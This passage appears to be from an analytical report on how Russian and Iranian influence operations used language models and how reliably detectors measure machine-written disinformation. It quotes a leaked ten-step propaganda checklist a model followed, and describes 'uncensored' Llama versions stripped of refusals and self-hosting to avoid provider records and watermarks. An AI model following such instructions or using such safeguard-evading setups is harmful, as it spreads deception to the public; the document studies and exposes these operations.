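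VIGINUM said in the SGDSN report that the sites consisted mainly of press articles that their operators had reworded with generative AI tools, but it named no model or provider. A footnote to that passage refers readers to the security company Recorded Future, whose research team, Insikt Group, had given CopyCop its name. Recorded Future (2024) had inferred AI rewriting from traces of prompts in the articles. The two organisations' statements about AI are therefore not clearly independent, and treating them as two findings may count the same leaked prompts twice. The same applies to later news coverage. Euronews (2025), for example, described French-language sites that rework genuine news with AI and credited Recorded Future with identifying them.

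Most of the French sites came later. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) lists 141 fake French outlets registered between February and June 2025. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, counted 139. VIGINUM's list of sites ended on 25 March, so its statement about AI cannot cover sites registered after that date.

### Recorded Future's case for Llama 3

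Recorded Future went further than VIGINUM and named a likely model. It concluded that the operators ran Llama 3 on their own servers, which avoids both provider records and watermarks, and that they used "uncensored" versions, which are altered to stop them refusing requests.

The evidence came from several places:

- An article of February 2025 on a fake US news site included a chatbot's reply that gave January 2023 as the limit of its knowledge.
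- John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that Western models were biased against Russian news. He mentioned an uncensored version of Llama and had asked the Russian news agency TASS for articles to train models on.
- In March 2025, a web address linked to Dougan showed a login page for Open WebUI, a program for chatting with privately hosted models.
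- In an interview with French television in June 2025, Dougan showed computer code that called Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines.

Recorded Future then looked for models that fitted these clues and picked Dolphin and Lexi, the two most popular uncensored versions of Llama on the main download sites.

This is good evidence that Dougan could run open models and was interested in Llama, but much weaker evidence of which model wrote the articles. Open WebUI and Ollama also work with other model families, including Mistral and Qwen. The knowledge date is only a rough match, because Recorded Future gives March 2023 for the Llama model it has in mind and acknowledges that the dates in models' answers are often inexact. A model's popularity makes it a candidate but doesn't show that this operator chose it. All the quoted leaks come from sites aimed at Americans, so the French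 sites could have used a different model.

Dougan's statements are the most direct evidence, but he is an unreliable witness. In October 2025 he told NewsGuard he had never heard of the French sites, and then praised the accuracy of their news.

Recorded Future also suggested that the operators kept publishing leaked replies because removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. In some of these replies, a model had trouble producing the data format that the operators' software expected. One leak, under an invented "exclusive" about a planned Russian attack on Ukraine, was a note from the model saying that its rewrite kept the key details of "the original text". The note suggests that a model reworded the story, but a person may have invented it.

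### Leaks and repeated sentences on 84 French sites

In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) examined PROPAGIA, their collection of 2,646 articles from 84 of the French sites, which VIGINUM or Recorded Future had linked to the operation. They compared these with 2,385 human-written articles on similar subjects from SIPA Ouest-France, a French newspaper group. Both sets date from December 2024 to December 2025. PROPAGIA contains what the team could still download as the sites were going offline, so it is not a random sample. All the sites have since shut down, but the operation continued. VIGINUM's deputy head told IRIS (2026), a French research institute, that Storm-1516 had targeted the local elections of March 2026.

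To find leaks, Icard and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3.6, read every article and sort any traces of AI generation into three types:

| Type of leak | Articles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the task | 115 | A note that the original article does not mention Macron |
| An adopted role | 81 | "expert with over 30 years of experience" |
| Stray English | 42 | "Toutef however" in a French text |

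The total is 238 articles, or 9% of the collection, on 50 of the 84 sites. In the fox8 botnet, leaks made up about 0.8% of the tweets.

The most informative leak was a checklist at the top of an article about Ghislaine Maxwell, the associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In it, the model went through ten instructions and noted how it had followed each one:

1. Extract the article.
2. Rewrite it in French.
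3. Make it different while keeping the essence.
4. Do not mention other media.
5. Condemn Macron.
6. Condemn Zelensky.
7. Condemn Ukraine's military leadership.
8. Focus on France's economic problems, if the original mentions them.
9. Talk about Putin positively.
10. Do not write about people the original does not mention.

The published article fits the checklist. It criticises Zelensky and praises Putin's "clear-sighted and objective vision", although neither man has any obvious connection to Maxwell. The checklist shows that the model started from an existing article and which political changes the operator wanted, neither of which a detector score could have shown. But it is the model's account of its instructions, and the original prompt may have been worded differently.

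Icard and colleagues conclude that the operators applied a fixed set of instructions systematically. The full list appears in one article, but shorter comments elsewhere, such as the note about Macron, suggest similar instructions. They also note that the collection as a whole fits these instructions. On average, 11% of the sentences in a PROPAGIA article contained quotations, compared with 32% in the press articles, and the tone was more negative. This adds little support for their conclusion, because propaganda by human writers would probably look similar. They cite an earlier study in which only 35% of the propaganda articles VIGINUM had identified in 2023 cited adequate sources, compared with 80% of mainstream articles.

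The leak counts are uncertain. Nobody checked Qwen's classifications against human judgements, and Icard and colleagues do not report running Qwen on the press articles, which would have given a false positive rate. At a rate of 1%, Qwen would wrongly flag about 26 of the 2,646 articles. If every site had the average of 31.5 articles, those errors would fall on about 23 of the 84 sites. One example of stray English, "Subscribe to get the latest posts sent to your email", is also the standard text of a newsletter box in WordPress, which the network's sites commonly use, so it may have come from the page layout rather than a model.

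The second kind of evidence was repetition. After removing duplicates, Icard and colleagues found that nearly 10% of PROPAGIA articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the press articles. They treat this overlap as a sign of machine generation, but it is better evidence that the sites belong together. Human copying explains it at least as well, and DCWeekly copied nearly everything word for word before it used AI. A model that reworded the same article separately for several sites would tend to produce less overlap, because its sentences would differ each time. Recorded Future also found that the operators mirrored some French sites on the addresses of others, which could easily explain the repeated text.

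The claim that the French articles were machine-written therefore depends mainly on the leaks. The evidence is close to conclusive for articles that contain an explicit comment on the task. It is good for other articles on the same sites, since the operators probably used the same process throughout. It is weakest for the 34 sites without a detected leak. Most leaks of the "adopted role" type came from one site. If the other leaks were spread evenly across articles, a site with the median 25 articles would have about a 22% chance of having none, and about 18 sites would be free of leaks, rather than 34. Uneven site sizes probably explain part of the gap, and some sites may have had a more careful editor or a different process.

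### The rewriting test

To find out which model the operators had used, Icard and colleagues turned to RAIDAR, a detection method from 2024. It relies on the idea that a language model asked to rewrite a text changes less if the text was written by a machine than if it was written by a human. The method needs only the text, so it works when investigators don't have access to the suspected model's internals.

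If one of the suspected Llama models wrote the PROPAGIA articles, it should change them less than the press articles when asked to rewrite both. Icard and colleagues tested three Llama models (Dolphin, Lexi and Meta's standard Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and four models that nobody suspected. Each model rewrote every article seven times, in response to French prompts such as "Polish this text in French" and "Improve this text in French".

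They measured the similarity between an article and its rewritten version as

similarity(t₁, t₂) = 1 − lev(t₁, t₂) / max(|t₁|, |t₂|)

Here t₁ is the original, t₂ is the rewrite, and |t₁| and |t₂| are their lengths in characters. The Levenshtein distance, lev, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Turning "the minister lied" into "the minister left" takes three substitutions. Both phrases have 17 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 3/17, or 0.82. Identical texts score 1. For each article and model, the researchers averaged the scores of the seven rewrites.

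| Rewriting model | Family | Suspected beforehand | Changes to PROPAGIA compared with press articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama 3 | Yes | Fewer |
| Dolphin | Llama 3 | Yes | Fewer |
| Lexi | Llama 3 | Yes | Fewer |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral | No | Fewer, with the largest gap |
| Zephyr-7B | Mistral | No | Fewer |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Qwen | No | No significant difference |
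| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma | No | More |

All three suspected models behaved as predicted, but so did Mistral and Zephyr, which is based on Mistral. The model that fitted the prediction best was not one of the three suspected.

### Whether the test points to Llama

In their abstract, Icard and colleagues write that the test supports Recorded Future's attribution to Llama 3 but also suggests that Mistral models were involved. Later, they suggest instead that the Llama and Mistral families share a signal, so the test can't distinguish between them. If so, the Mistral result is no reason to think that the operators used Mistral, and the Llama result is only a weak reason to think that they used Llama.

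They also describe the results for Qwen and Gemma as consistent with nobody having suspected those models. But nobody suspected Mistral or Zephyr either, and both passed. It would be inconsistent to count the unsuspected models that failed as support for the Llama theory and explain away the ones that passed.

Dolphin and Lexi are altered versions of Llama 3, so the three Llama results are not separate confirmations. Of the four model families, Llama and Mistral passed while Qwen and Gemma did not, so the test gives no reason to prefer Llama over Mistral. If Llama wrote the articles, one of the three other families passed without having written them. If that were the usual rate, and the true author always passed, Llama's pass would have a likelihood ratio of about 3. Three families are far too few to estimate the rate, but the calculation gives an idea of how weak the evidence is.

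The effects are also small. Across the seven models, the collection an article came from accounted for only about 2% of the variation in similarity between articles. If the scores follow bell curves, a random PROPAGIA article would have about a 58% chance of a higher average score than a random press article. The gap was larger for some individual models. The probability of such a difference by chance was still only about 1 in 10²⁵, because the test used some 5,000 articles. With that many articles, almost any real difference between the two collections will be statistically significant, whatever its cause.

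Icard and colleagues acknowledge that the two collections, one of propaganda and the other of professional journalism, differ in purpose and sources as well as in authorship. The press articles contain nearly three times the share of quotations and are longer, with a median of 18 sentences compared with 14. A model asked to make a text more concise may well cut more from a longer one. Any of these differences could affect how much a model changes a text, and the effect could vary from one model to another. The results for Gemma suggest that something of this kind happened. Gemma made significantly more changes to the supposedly machine-written articles, whereas the method predicts fewer changes to machine text in general.

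The study lacks a sample of text written by a known model. The researchers could have had each of the seven models rewrite some of the press articles under the ten leaked instructions, then tested the results. This would have shown whether Llama makes fewer changes to its own text than to Mistral's, and whether Mistral makes few changes to any machine text. If Mistral does, its strong result would not be evidence of who wrote the PROPAGIA articles. The main test took about 668 hours of computing on powerful graphics processors. At the same rate, testing 300 articles from each of the seven models would take about 280 hours.

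Even a good control would compare only the models on the list. All seven are small, with between seven and nine billion parameters, and none comes from OpenAI, Google's Gemini line or DeepSeek. The operators may also have used several models over the year. On present evidence, Llama 3 is a reasonable guess, based mainly on Dougan's statements and software. The articles themselves don't establish the model's family or version.

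### What tied the sites to Russia

Almost all the evidence about who ran the sites came from outside the articles. Linvill and Warren found that when DCWeekly relaunched in 2021, it shared an internet address with Dougan's personal website and several of his other projects. An early registration record named "Mark Dugan" as the domain's owner. The site also shared a security certificate with Falcon Eye Tech, a security firm linked to Dougan. Any one of these links might have an innocent explanation, but together they make a strong case that Dougan was involved.

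VIGINUM found similar links for later sites. In May 2024, a fake French outlet, infosindependants.fr, published an invented interview about Paris renaming a bridge after the Red Army. According to SGDSN, the site shared an internet address with Falcon Eye Tech's website and at least ten other sites linked to Dougan. Some links are weaker. VIGINUM connected a fake website for President Macron's electoral coalition to the network partly because its address was close to those of other CopyCop sites. Commercial hosting companies often give neighbouring addresses to unrelated customers, so closeness alone proves little, but Microsoft and Recorded Future had also linked the fake coalition site to the network.

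Recorded Future found mirrors of some of the 2025 French sites at addresses that combined two domains, such as actualitespourtous.fr.expressactus.fr. Only someone who controls expressactus.fr can create an address that ends in it, so a copy of another site there suggests that the same people ran both. Recorded Future also found 43 throwaway email addresses that the operators had used to register groups of French sites. A related site, part of a fake fact-checking network, was on a server in Russia that also appeared to host several of Dougan's personal projects.

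VIGINUM concluded that Dougan was responsible for registering and maintaining the network. The SGDSN report describes other Russian groups that also published there, including a foundation created by the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. Recorded Future uses CopyCop and Storm-1516 as names for the same network, whereas VIGINUM treats CopyCop as a set of websites that Storm-1516 and others use. On VIGINUM's account, an article's presence on a CopyCop site is good evidence of who ran the site but weaker evidence of who prepared the article.

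The case for state sponsorship depends on intelligence documents and government statements. In October 2024, The Washington Post, citing documents from a European intelligence service, reported that Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, had helped Dougan obtain a server for generating text and deepfakes. That December, the US Treasury sanctioned a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, and its director, accusing the think tank of directing and paying for disinformation about the US election with GRU support. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) publicly blamed Russian actors for 77 campaigns.

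VIGINUM was more cautious about the individuals involved. The documents accused Yury Khoroshenky, reportedly an officer of GRU unit 29155, of financing and coordinating the operation. VIGINUM found a man with the same first name and a very similar surname on the programme of a 2022 conference in Moscow, where Dougan was also due to appear. The programme listed him as deputy director of the think tank. Leaked personal data for a Yury Khoroshenky gave the address of the GRU's headquarters. But VIGINUM could not confirm that Khoroshenky or unit 29155 took a direct part in Storm-1516.

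## Counting machine-written text in disinformation datasets

The research on fox8 and Storm-1516 began with particular accounts and websites. Other researchers have run detectors on large collections of posts and articles to estimate how much online disinformation is machine-written. The estimate can be roughly right even when many individual flags are wrong, but only if researchers correct for the detector's errors.

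Hans Hanley and Zakir Durumeric of Stanford University made one of the first large counts in *Machine-Made Media* (2024). They trained a detector on news text and ran it on more than 15 million articles from 3,074 news sites. Between January 2022 and May 2023, the relative number of articles the detector classified as machine-written rose by 57% on mainstream sites and by 474% on misinformation sites. Small sites accounted for most of the growth.

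Growth rates like these depend heavily on the detector's false positive rate, because ChatGPT did not exist in January 2022 and many of the earliest flags were probably errors. Suppose the machine-written share of a site's articles rises from zero to 4%, and a detector catches all of them. With a false positive rate of 1%, the share of articles flagged rises from 1% to about 5%, an increase of roughly 400%. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the increase is roughly 4,000%.

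### Two detectors on fact-checked posts

*Beyond Speculation* (Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) looked for machine-written text in four collections that probably contain disinformation or propaganda. The main one, MultiClaim, consists of claims that professional fact-checkers examined and social media posts that match them. It has about 25,000 posts for each year from 2021 to 2023 and ends in March 2024.

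The researchers built two detectors on Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google, and trained them on different data. They flagged a post only if one detector's estimated probability of machine authorship was 1.0 and the other's was above zero. For posts in Arabic, German, Italian and Russian, they ignored scores of 1.0 from one of the detectors because it had wrongly flagged more than 10% of human-written texts in those languages.

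This rule flagged 0.93% of the posts from 2021, 1.85% of those from 2023 and 2.15% of those from early 2024. Macko and colleagues conclude that models had generated or modified at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts.

They also give a much wider estimate, "at least 1.5% to 15%", based on each detector's average score. One detector's average rose from 0.04 in 2021 to 0.05 in 2023, and the other's from 0.27 to 0.36. But if the scores were real probabilities, an average of 0.27 would mean that machines wrote about 27% of the 2021 posts, which is not credible for the year before ChatGPT. The average could also rise if many human-written posts scored slightly higher, so the shares of flagged posts are better evidence.

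### Whether 93% of the flags are correct

Macko and colleagues multiplied the flagged share, 1.85%, by a precision of 0.93 to get their figure of "at least 1.7%". This was the lowest precision on five benchmarks of texts with known origins, and they assume that at least 93% of the flags on real posts are also correct.

The assumption fails because precision depends on the base rate. In MIX, the benchmark with the lowest precision, half of the roughly 200,000 texts are machine-written. The rule correctly flagged about 69,200 of them and wrongly flagged about 4,700 human texts, so 94% of the flags were correct. In 100,000 posts of which 2% were machine-written, the same error rates would give about 1,380 correct flags and 4,660 false ones, a precision of 23%.

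| Benchmark | Machine-written share | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision on the benchmark | Precision at a 2% base rate | Share of posts flagged at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MULTITuDE | 89% | 74.4% | 0.93% | 99.85% | 62% | 2.4% |
| MultiSocial | 87% | 49.9% | 1.08% | 99.69% | 49% | 2.1% |
| SemEval | 52% | 98.5% | 5.79% | 94.90% | 26% | 7.6% |
| GenAI | 51% | 51.9% | 0.25% | 99.55% | 81% | 1.3% |
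| MIX | 50% | 69.2% | 4.76% | 93.58% | 23% | 6.0% |

At a 2% base rate, precision could range from 23% to 81%, depending on which benchmark resembles the real posts. The lowest figures are too pessimistic for MultiClaim, because with the false positive rates from MIX or SemEval, the rule would have flagged around 5% of the 2021 posts even if people had written all of them, but it flagged only 0.93%. The collection's own older posts are therefore a better guide to the false positive rate than any of the benchmarks.

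### Correcting the count

The flagged share of a collection, f, combines correct and false flags:

f = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR

Here π is the machine-written share of the posts, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. Solving for π gives

π = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen adjustment, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) applies it to scientific papers, using papers from before language models as the control. The made-up example about court complaints in an earlier section used the same arithmetic.

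If every flag from 2021 was an error, the false positive rate is 0.93%. MultiSocial is the benchmark most like MultiClaim, since it contains real social media posts in 22 languages, and its true positive rate is 49.9%. The machine-written share in 2023 is then (1.85 − 0.93) / (49.9 − 0.93), or about 1.9%. For 25,000 posts, that works out as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
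| Machine-written | 234 | 236 | 470 |
| Human-written | 228 | 24,302 | 24,530 |
| Total | 462 | 24,538 | 25,000 |

About half of the flagged posts are human-written, and the rule misses about half of the machine-written posts. These two errors nearly cancel out, which is the only reason the estimate of 1.9% is close to the paper's own 1.7%. A journalist could report that models wrote roughly 2% of the posts in the collection, but an accusation against the author of a flagged post on this evidence would be mistaken about half the time. A flag has a likelihood ratio of about 54, so it would be strong evidence if the prior odds were even.

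### What the corrected figure assumes

Sampling error alone gives a range of about 1.5% to 2.3% for 2023, if the posts are independent. The real range is wider, because MultiClaim includes posts that repeat the same claim and may share much of their wording.

The calculation also assumes that no model wrote any of the 2021 posts. Macko and colleagues point out that some of the early flagged posts could come from older software, such as machine translators. If the actual false positive rate was 0.5%, the machine-written share in 2023 would be 2.7%, and about 74% of the flags would be correct.

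The assumption that the false positive rate stayed the same from 2021 to 2023 is more doubtful. Fact-checkers take up different stories each year, so the mix of topics, languages and platforms can change. The rule flagged 4.7% of the Polish posts in MultiClaim. Suppose Polish posts had replaced a tenth of the collection, and the rule flags 1% of posts in the language they replaced. The share of posts flagged would have risen by 0.37 percentage points, or 40% of the observed increase, even if nobody had used a model.

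The true positive rate is uncertain too. Seven models produced the machine-written texts in MultiSocial by paraphrasing real posts three times over, and operators may use other models or instructions. One of the detectors had also trained on different posts from the same dataset, which probably makes the 49.9% figure too high. When Visokay and colleagues excluded benchmarks that overlapped with their main detector's training data, the detector's true positive rate on fully machine-written English text fell from 90% to 73%. Keeping those benchmarks would have made their estimate about 20% too low.

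If the true positive rate on MultiClaim was only 25%, models wrote 3.8% of the 2023 posts. If it was 98.5%, as on SemEval, they wrote 0.9%. In either case, about half of the flags are correct, because the share of posts flagged in 2023 was about twice the share flagged in 2021. So the finding that a flag is unreliable depends less on the true positive rate than the estimate of 1.9% does.

Some of these problems can be fixed. In their study of web pages, Visokay and colleagues estimated separate false positive rates by language, length and kind of site, and allowed the rates to shift after 2021. They also ran the commercial detector Pangram 4 on 20,100 pages from before 2022. Pangram flagged two, neither among the 1,593 that their main detector had flagged, which is good evidence that those 1,593 flags were errors. Running another detector on the 2021 posts in MultiClaim would be a similar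 check, but it would be less reliable on short posts. For the same reason, Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters and draw no conclusions about social media.

Even a perfect count would describe only the posts in MultiClaim. Fact-checkers concentrate on claims that are spreading widely or look suspicious, so a machine-written post that nobody noticed is unlikely to be in the collection.

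### Comparing languages, platforms and political sides

Macko and colleagues found that the share of posts flagged as machine-written varied widely between languages and was highest in Polish (4.7%) and French (4.2%). It varied less between platforms, from 0.64% on X to 1.29% on Facebook and 1.5% on Instagram. They interpret the uneven pattern as a sign of targeted misuse, but the figures combine posts from before and after ChatGPT's release and are not corrected separately for each language or platform.

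The study of scientific papers shows that an uncorrected comparison can mislead. One of its two methods classified 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers from the years before language models as machine-written. Anyone comparing the raw figures would have concluded that reviews were nearly seven times as likely to be machine-written, although hardly anyone could have used AI at the time.

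Something similar may explain the figures for Polish and French. Macko and colleagues restricted a detector only in languages where its benchmark false positive rate exceeded 10%, so they would not have restricted it in a language with a rate of 5%. The share of Polish posts flagged in 2021 would help settle the question, because if it was already 4%, most of the Polish flags are errors.

The rule can also create differences between languages. On Facebook posts about the war in Gaza, from October 2023 to January 2024, it flagged over 10% of the French texts, about 4.7% of the English ones and under 0.5% of the Arabic, Hebrew and Hindi ones. In Arabic, a post could be flagged only if one particular detector was fully confident, whereas in French either detector was enough, so part of the gap between the two languages may come from the rule. The collection has no posts from before ChatGPT's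 release to use as a control.

In the same collection, the rule flagged 5.11% of texts that annotators had labelled "Biased against Israel" and 3.13% of those labelled "Biased against Palestine". Fewer than 1,000 texts had the first label, so at most about 50 of them were flagged. If a larger share of the texts with that label were in French, language alone could explain the difference.

There is little evidence that disinformation contains more machine-written text than other writing does. In a collection of English news articles about US elections, the rule flagged 3.27% of the fake articles and 2.61% of the real ones. In MultiClaim, it flagged 1.36% of the posts that fact-checkers had rated false and 0.76% of those they had rated true. But only 786 posts were rated true, so the rule flagged just six of them, and a rate of 1.36% would have meant about 11. Macko and colleagues acknowledge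 that their results do not indicate significantly more use of models for disinformation than for legitimate purposes.

Estimates for ordinary social media are similar to the 1.9% in MultiClaim. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites one study that applied a detector to 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 and estimated that models had written about 2.5% of them. The periods and detectors differ too much for a close comparison.

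### The rise on X before the 2024 election

The steepest increase in the paper comes from posts on X about the 2024 US election. The rule flagged 0.44% of the January sample and 2.39% of the November sample, with between 8,700 and 10,000 posts for each month. (The paper's description of the dataset gives May 2024 as the start of collection, which does not fit a figure for January.)

These numbers support a stronger conclusion than those from MultiClaim if the false positive rate stayed the same during the year. That rate can't have been much above 0.44%, or the rule would have flagged more posts in January. If MultiSocial's true positive rate also applies, the machine-written share rose by about 3.9 percentage points, and at least 82% of the November flags were correct.

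The weak point is again the assumption that the false positive rate stayed the same. The November posts stop on the 6th, the day after the election, so they cover less than a week, when people were urging each other to vote and reacting to results. If the rule wrongly flagged a message that appeared 100 times in a sample of 10,000, that message alone would add one percentage point, about half the observed rise. Removing duplicates would fix this problem. The best control for the general style of election-week posts would be the same week in an earlier election year. *Synthetic Politics* (2025), which studies AI content on X during the 2024 election, mentions a suitable collection of 2020 election posts from before ChatGPT.

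If the increase is real, it could come from lawful and open campaigning. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) collected text and images from the websites, X accounts and emails of candidates for US office, starting from a list of 12,977. They found that detectable AI content rose significantly between 2023 and 2025, and that campaigns using it often did not disclose it. For text, they used Pangram and treated its output as an estimate subject to error. They had to drop texts under 70 tokens, the detector's minimum, which would exclude many posts on X. The rise that Macko and colleagues report could include text from candidates' own staff, their supporters and a foreign influence operation, and the detector's flags don't distinguish between these sources.

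### Grouping posts to find campaigns

An investigator usually wants to find a campaign, so the timing and topics of posts may be more useful than a count of machine-written posts. Older methods looked for bursts of similarly worded messages. In *Lost in Transformation*, Grimme, Pohl and colleagues (2023) point out that a campaign can evade these methods by using a language model to word every message differently. They found that classifying messages as human or machine over time could reveal such campaigns, even with unreliable classifiers, as long as a campaign released a large amount of artificial content at once.

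Volume matters because flags across many posts can be stronger evidence than a flag on one. Suppose a weak detector flags 30% of machine-written posts and 10% of human-written ones, so a single flag has a likelihood ratio of only 3. Among 40 posts on one topic in one hour, it would flag about 12 if a model wrote them all and about four if people did. If the detector's errors are independent, about one in 2,600 groups of 40 human-written posts would get 12 or more flags. If a model wrote just ten of the 40, the expected number of flags would be six, and about one in five human-written groups would get at least that many by chance.

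Christian Grimme, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, develops this idea further in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (2026), which combines the detector's results for single messages by time, user and topic. To test the method, he had GPT write artificial messages and placed them in streams of real posts. A detector based on RoBERTa, an older language model, performed best on single messages. In the synthetic campaigns, the combined method recovered clear patterns of what he calls micro-campaigns.

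Grimme then applied the method to data from the 2024 US presidential election and reported growing amounts of AI-generated content, along with coordinated activity across users, time windows and emerging topics. The synthetic tests show that the method can find planted campaigns, but not that the patterns in the election data are campaigns, because nobody has a list of which election posts a model wrote or which accounts were working together. His conclusion that the findings "demonstrate that artificial micro-campaigns can be identified" is well supported for the planted campaigns but much less so for real ones.

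People often post similar text at the same time without coordinating. After a debate, thousands of people post about the same remark within minutes, and supporters paste the same slogan. If the detector wrongly flags the slogan, it flags every copy, and the group looks like an automated campaign. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. An analyst who sorted the posts from an election into 100,000 groups of 40 would expect about 38 groups written entirely by humans to reach 12 flags, even if the detector's errors were independent.

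*TeleTwin* (2026) offers a more demanding test, with campaigns planted among up to 195 ordinary Telegram channels. The researchers set each detector's threshold to find 80% of the campaign channels, then measure the share of ordinary channels it wrongly flags on each political side. A detector that flags one side's channels more often "would be learning politics rather than coordination". In a second version, simulated channels react to one another's posts. Ordinary channels can then forward a campaign message or restate it in their own words within a day, as real users do when they believe a false story. A method that groups posts by topic and time could easily mistake these channels for part of the campaign.

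### Graphika's review of nine operations

Researchers can also start from operations they already know and ask how many use AI. Graphika, a company that analyses social media, did this in 2025 for nine ongoing influence operations, including some it links to the Chinese and Russian governments. A forum post by BumRushDaShow (2025), *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'*, excerpts an NBC News story about the review. According to the excerpt, all nine operations had increasingly used generative AI for images, videos, text or translations. Graphika judged the content low quality and found that it attracted little engagement.

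The excerpt gives no method for identifying AI use and no error rate, so the count of nine is weaker evidence about text than it may seem. The count is of operations rather than posts, so an operation that published a few AI-generated images would count as much as one that used a model for every article. An obviously artificial video can show that an operation used AI, but not who or what wrote its posts.

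The judgement about quality also depends on how the analysts recognised AI content. If they relied on visible flaws, such as distorted images, clumsy translations or leaked prompts, they would have missed the better AI content. What they found would then look poor even if most of the AI content the operations produced was not.

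## OpenAI's account records and two campaigns disclosed in 2026

The company that runs a chatbot can see which accounts used it, what they asked for and what the model produced. OpenAI has used these records to expose about 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which OpenAI published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian operation the company called "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one it called "Bogus Bylines".

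### What the Dark Clark operators asked ChatGPT to do

The Russian accounts tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators mainly wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and appeared to be in Russia. They connected through VPNs, services that hide a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia. Language and VPN use are weak evidence of an influence operation, since millions of people outside Russia speak Russian and ordinary users in Russia also need a VPN to reach ChatGPT.

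The operators revealed much more through the work they requested. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they mostly used ChatGPT to write reports about their activities for unnamed superiors. They also generated some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. But in most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

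In one internal report, the operators described a hoax in Peru in May 2026. They claimed to have emailed schools in the name of Lima's regional education directorate, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews, so such events were bound to anger people in Poland. NPR found a Peruvian news story about one event at a school and a Polish report on it, which prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban for Bandera's supporters.

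The account records show that the operators claimed this success, and the press coverage shows that an event took place, but neither shows that the fake email caused it. This matters because, as OpenAI warned, the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. An internal report written before the press coverage would be good evidence that the operators were behind the event, and a copy of the email from one of the schools would be even better evidence.

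OpenAI used the Breakout Scale to grade the impact of both operations. Ben Nimmo devised the scale in 2020, before he joined the company to investigate influence operations. The table also includes two other operations discussed later in this section.

| Category | How far the material spread | Operations OpenAI has placed here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | |
| 2 | Several platforms, without significant spread to real communities | Iranian comments; "Stop News" (revised rating) |
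| 3 | Several platforms, with some spread to real audiences | International Burke Institute (lower end) |
| 4 | News media | Iranian articles |
| 5 | Public figures | Dark Clark |
| 6 | A policy response or a call for violence | |

Dark Clark is the first Category 5 operation that OpenAI has reported disrupting. The scale grades an operation by the furthest point any of its stories reached, so a single politician's reaction can decide the grade. It does not measure how many people believed the story. Dark Clark's grade also depends on its operators' claim to have caused the Peruvian event.

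### Original research by unwitting staff

The operators appeared to control the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Using the invented identity "Mia Clark", they hired, paid and directed local researchers. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, reports that OpenAI identified more than 60 articles published through the centre. Many contained original research by these employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

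Suppose an investigator ran 60 such articles, all written by humans, through a detector with a 1% false positive rate. If the errors were independent, the detector would have about a 55% chance of flagging none of them. That result would be correct for every article, but an investigator who took it as a sign that the centre was genuine would miss the operation. If one of the researchers had used a chatbot to polish an article, the detector might flag it. That flag could also be correct, but it would cast suspicion on an employee who had done nothing wrong.

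There would also be little text to run through the detector elsewhere in the operation, because the reports to superiors were private and the public would hear the scripts as audio. The fake leaked documents are the best candidates for a test, although a positive result would not prove that a document was forged.

OpenAI's finding about how the operators used AI applies only to its own products. The operators may have written their reports in ChatGPT and their propaganda with another company's model. Similarly, OpenAI can check whether the banned accounts generated the centre's articles, but it can't see whether the staff used Claude or Gemini.

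### The Iranian articles and their false bylines

The Iranian operators relied on ChatGPT more heavily for published text. They invented seven journalists, used the model to improve long English articles about the US-Iran conflict, and drafted emails offering them to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in roughly a dozen outlets, dating from July 2025 to October 2026. The operators also generated internal reports and batches of social media comments in English and Persian.

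The accounts appeared to originate in Iran, used mainly Persian prompts and connected through VPNs. OpenAI thought the activity was consistent with a company running influence campaigns for hire, but could not identify the company. It also did not say who, if anyone, was paying.

A good detector might well flag many of these articles, as Pangram did with the abstracts that Gemini had reworked. But it would be just as likely to flag the work of an Iranian academic who writes under her own name and asks ChatGPT to improve her English. The articles were deceptive because of their false bylines, which an editor could have checked with a video call or a message to a previous employer.

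OpenAI placed the articles in Category 4 because they reached real news outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. The follower count is weak evidence of how many people read a particular article. The comments drew few likes, views or replies. Darren Linvill, whose work on DCWeekly is described in an earlier section, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write authentic-sounding text, which a similar operation would have struggled to do a few years earlier.

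### The Burke Institute and the request to hide Russian origins

Six weeks before this report, OpenAI had disclosed a campaign built around another research body. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. The institute's website featured a "sovereignty index" that portrayed Russia favourably.

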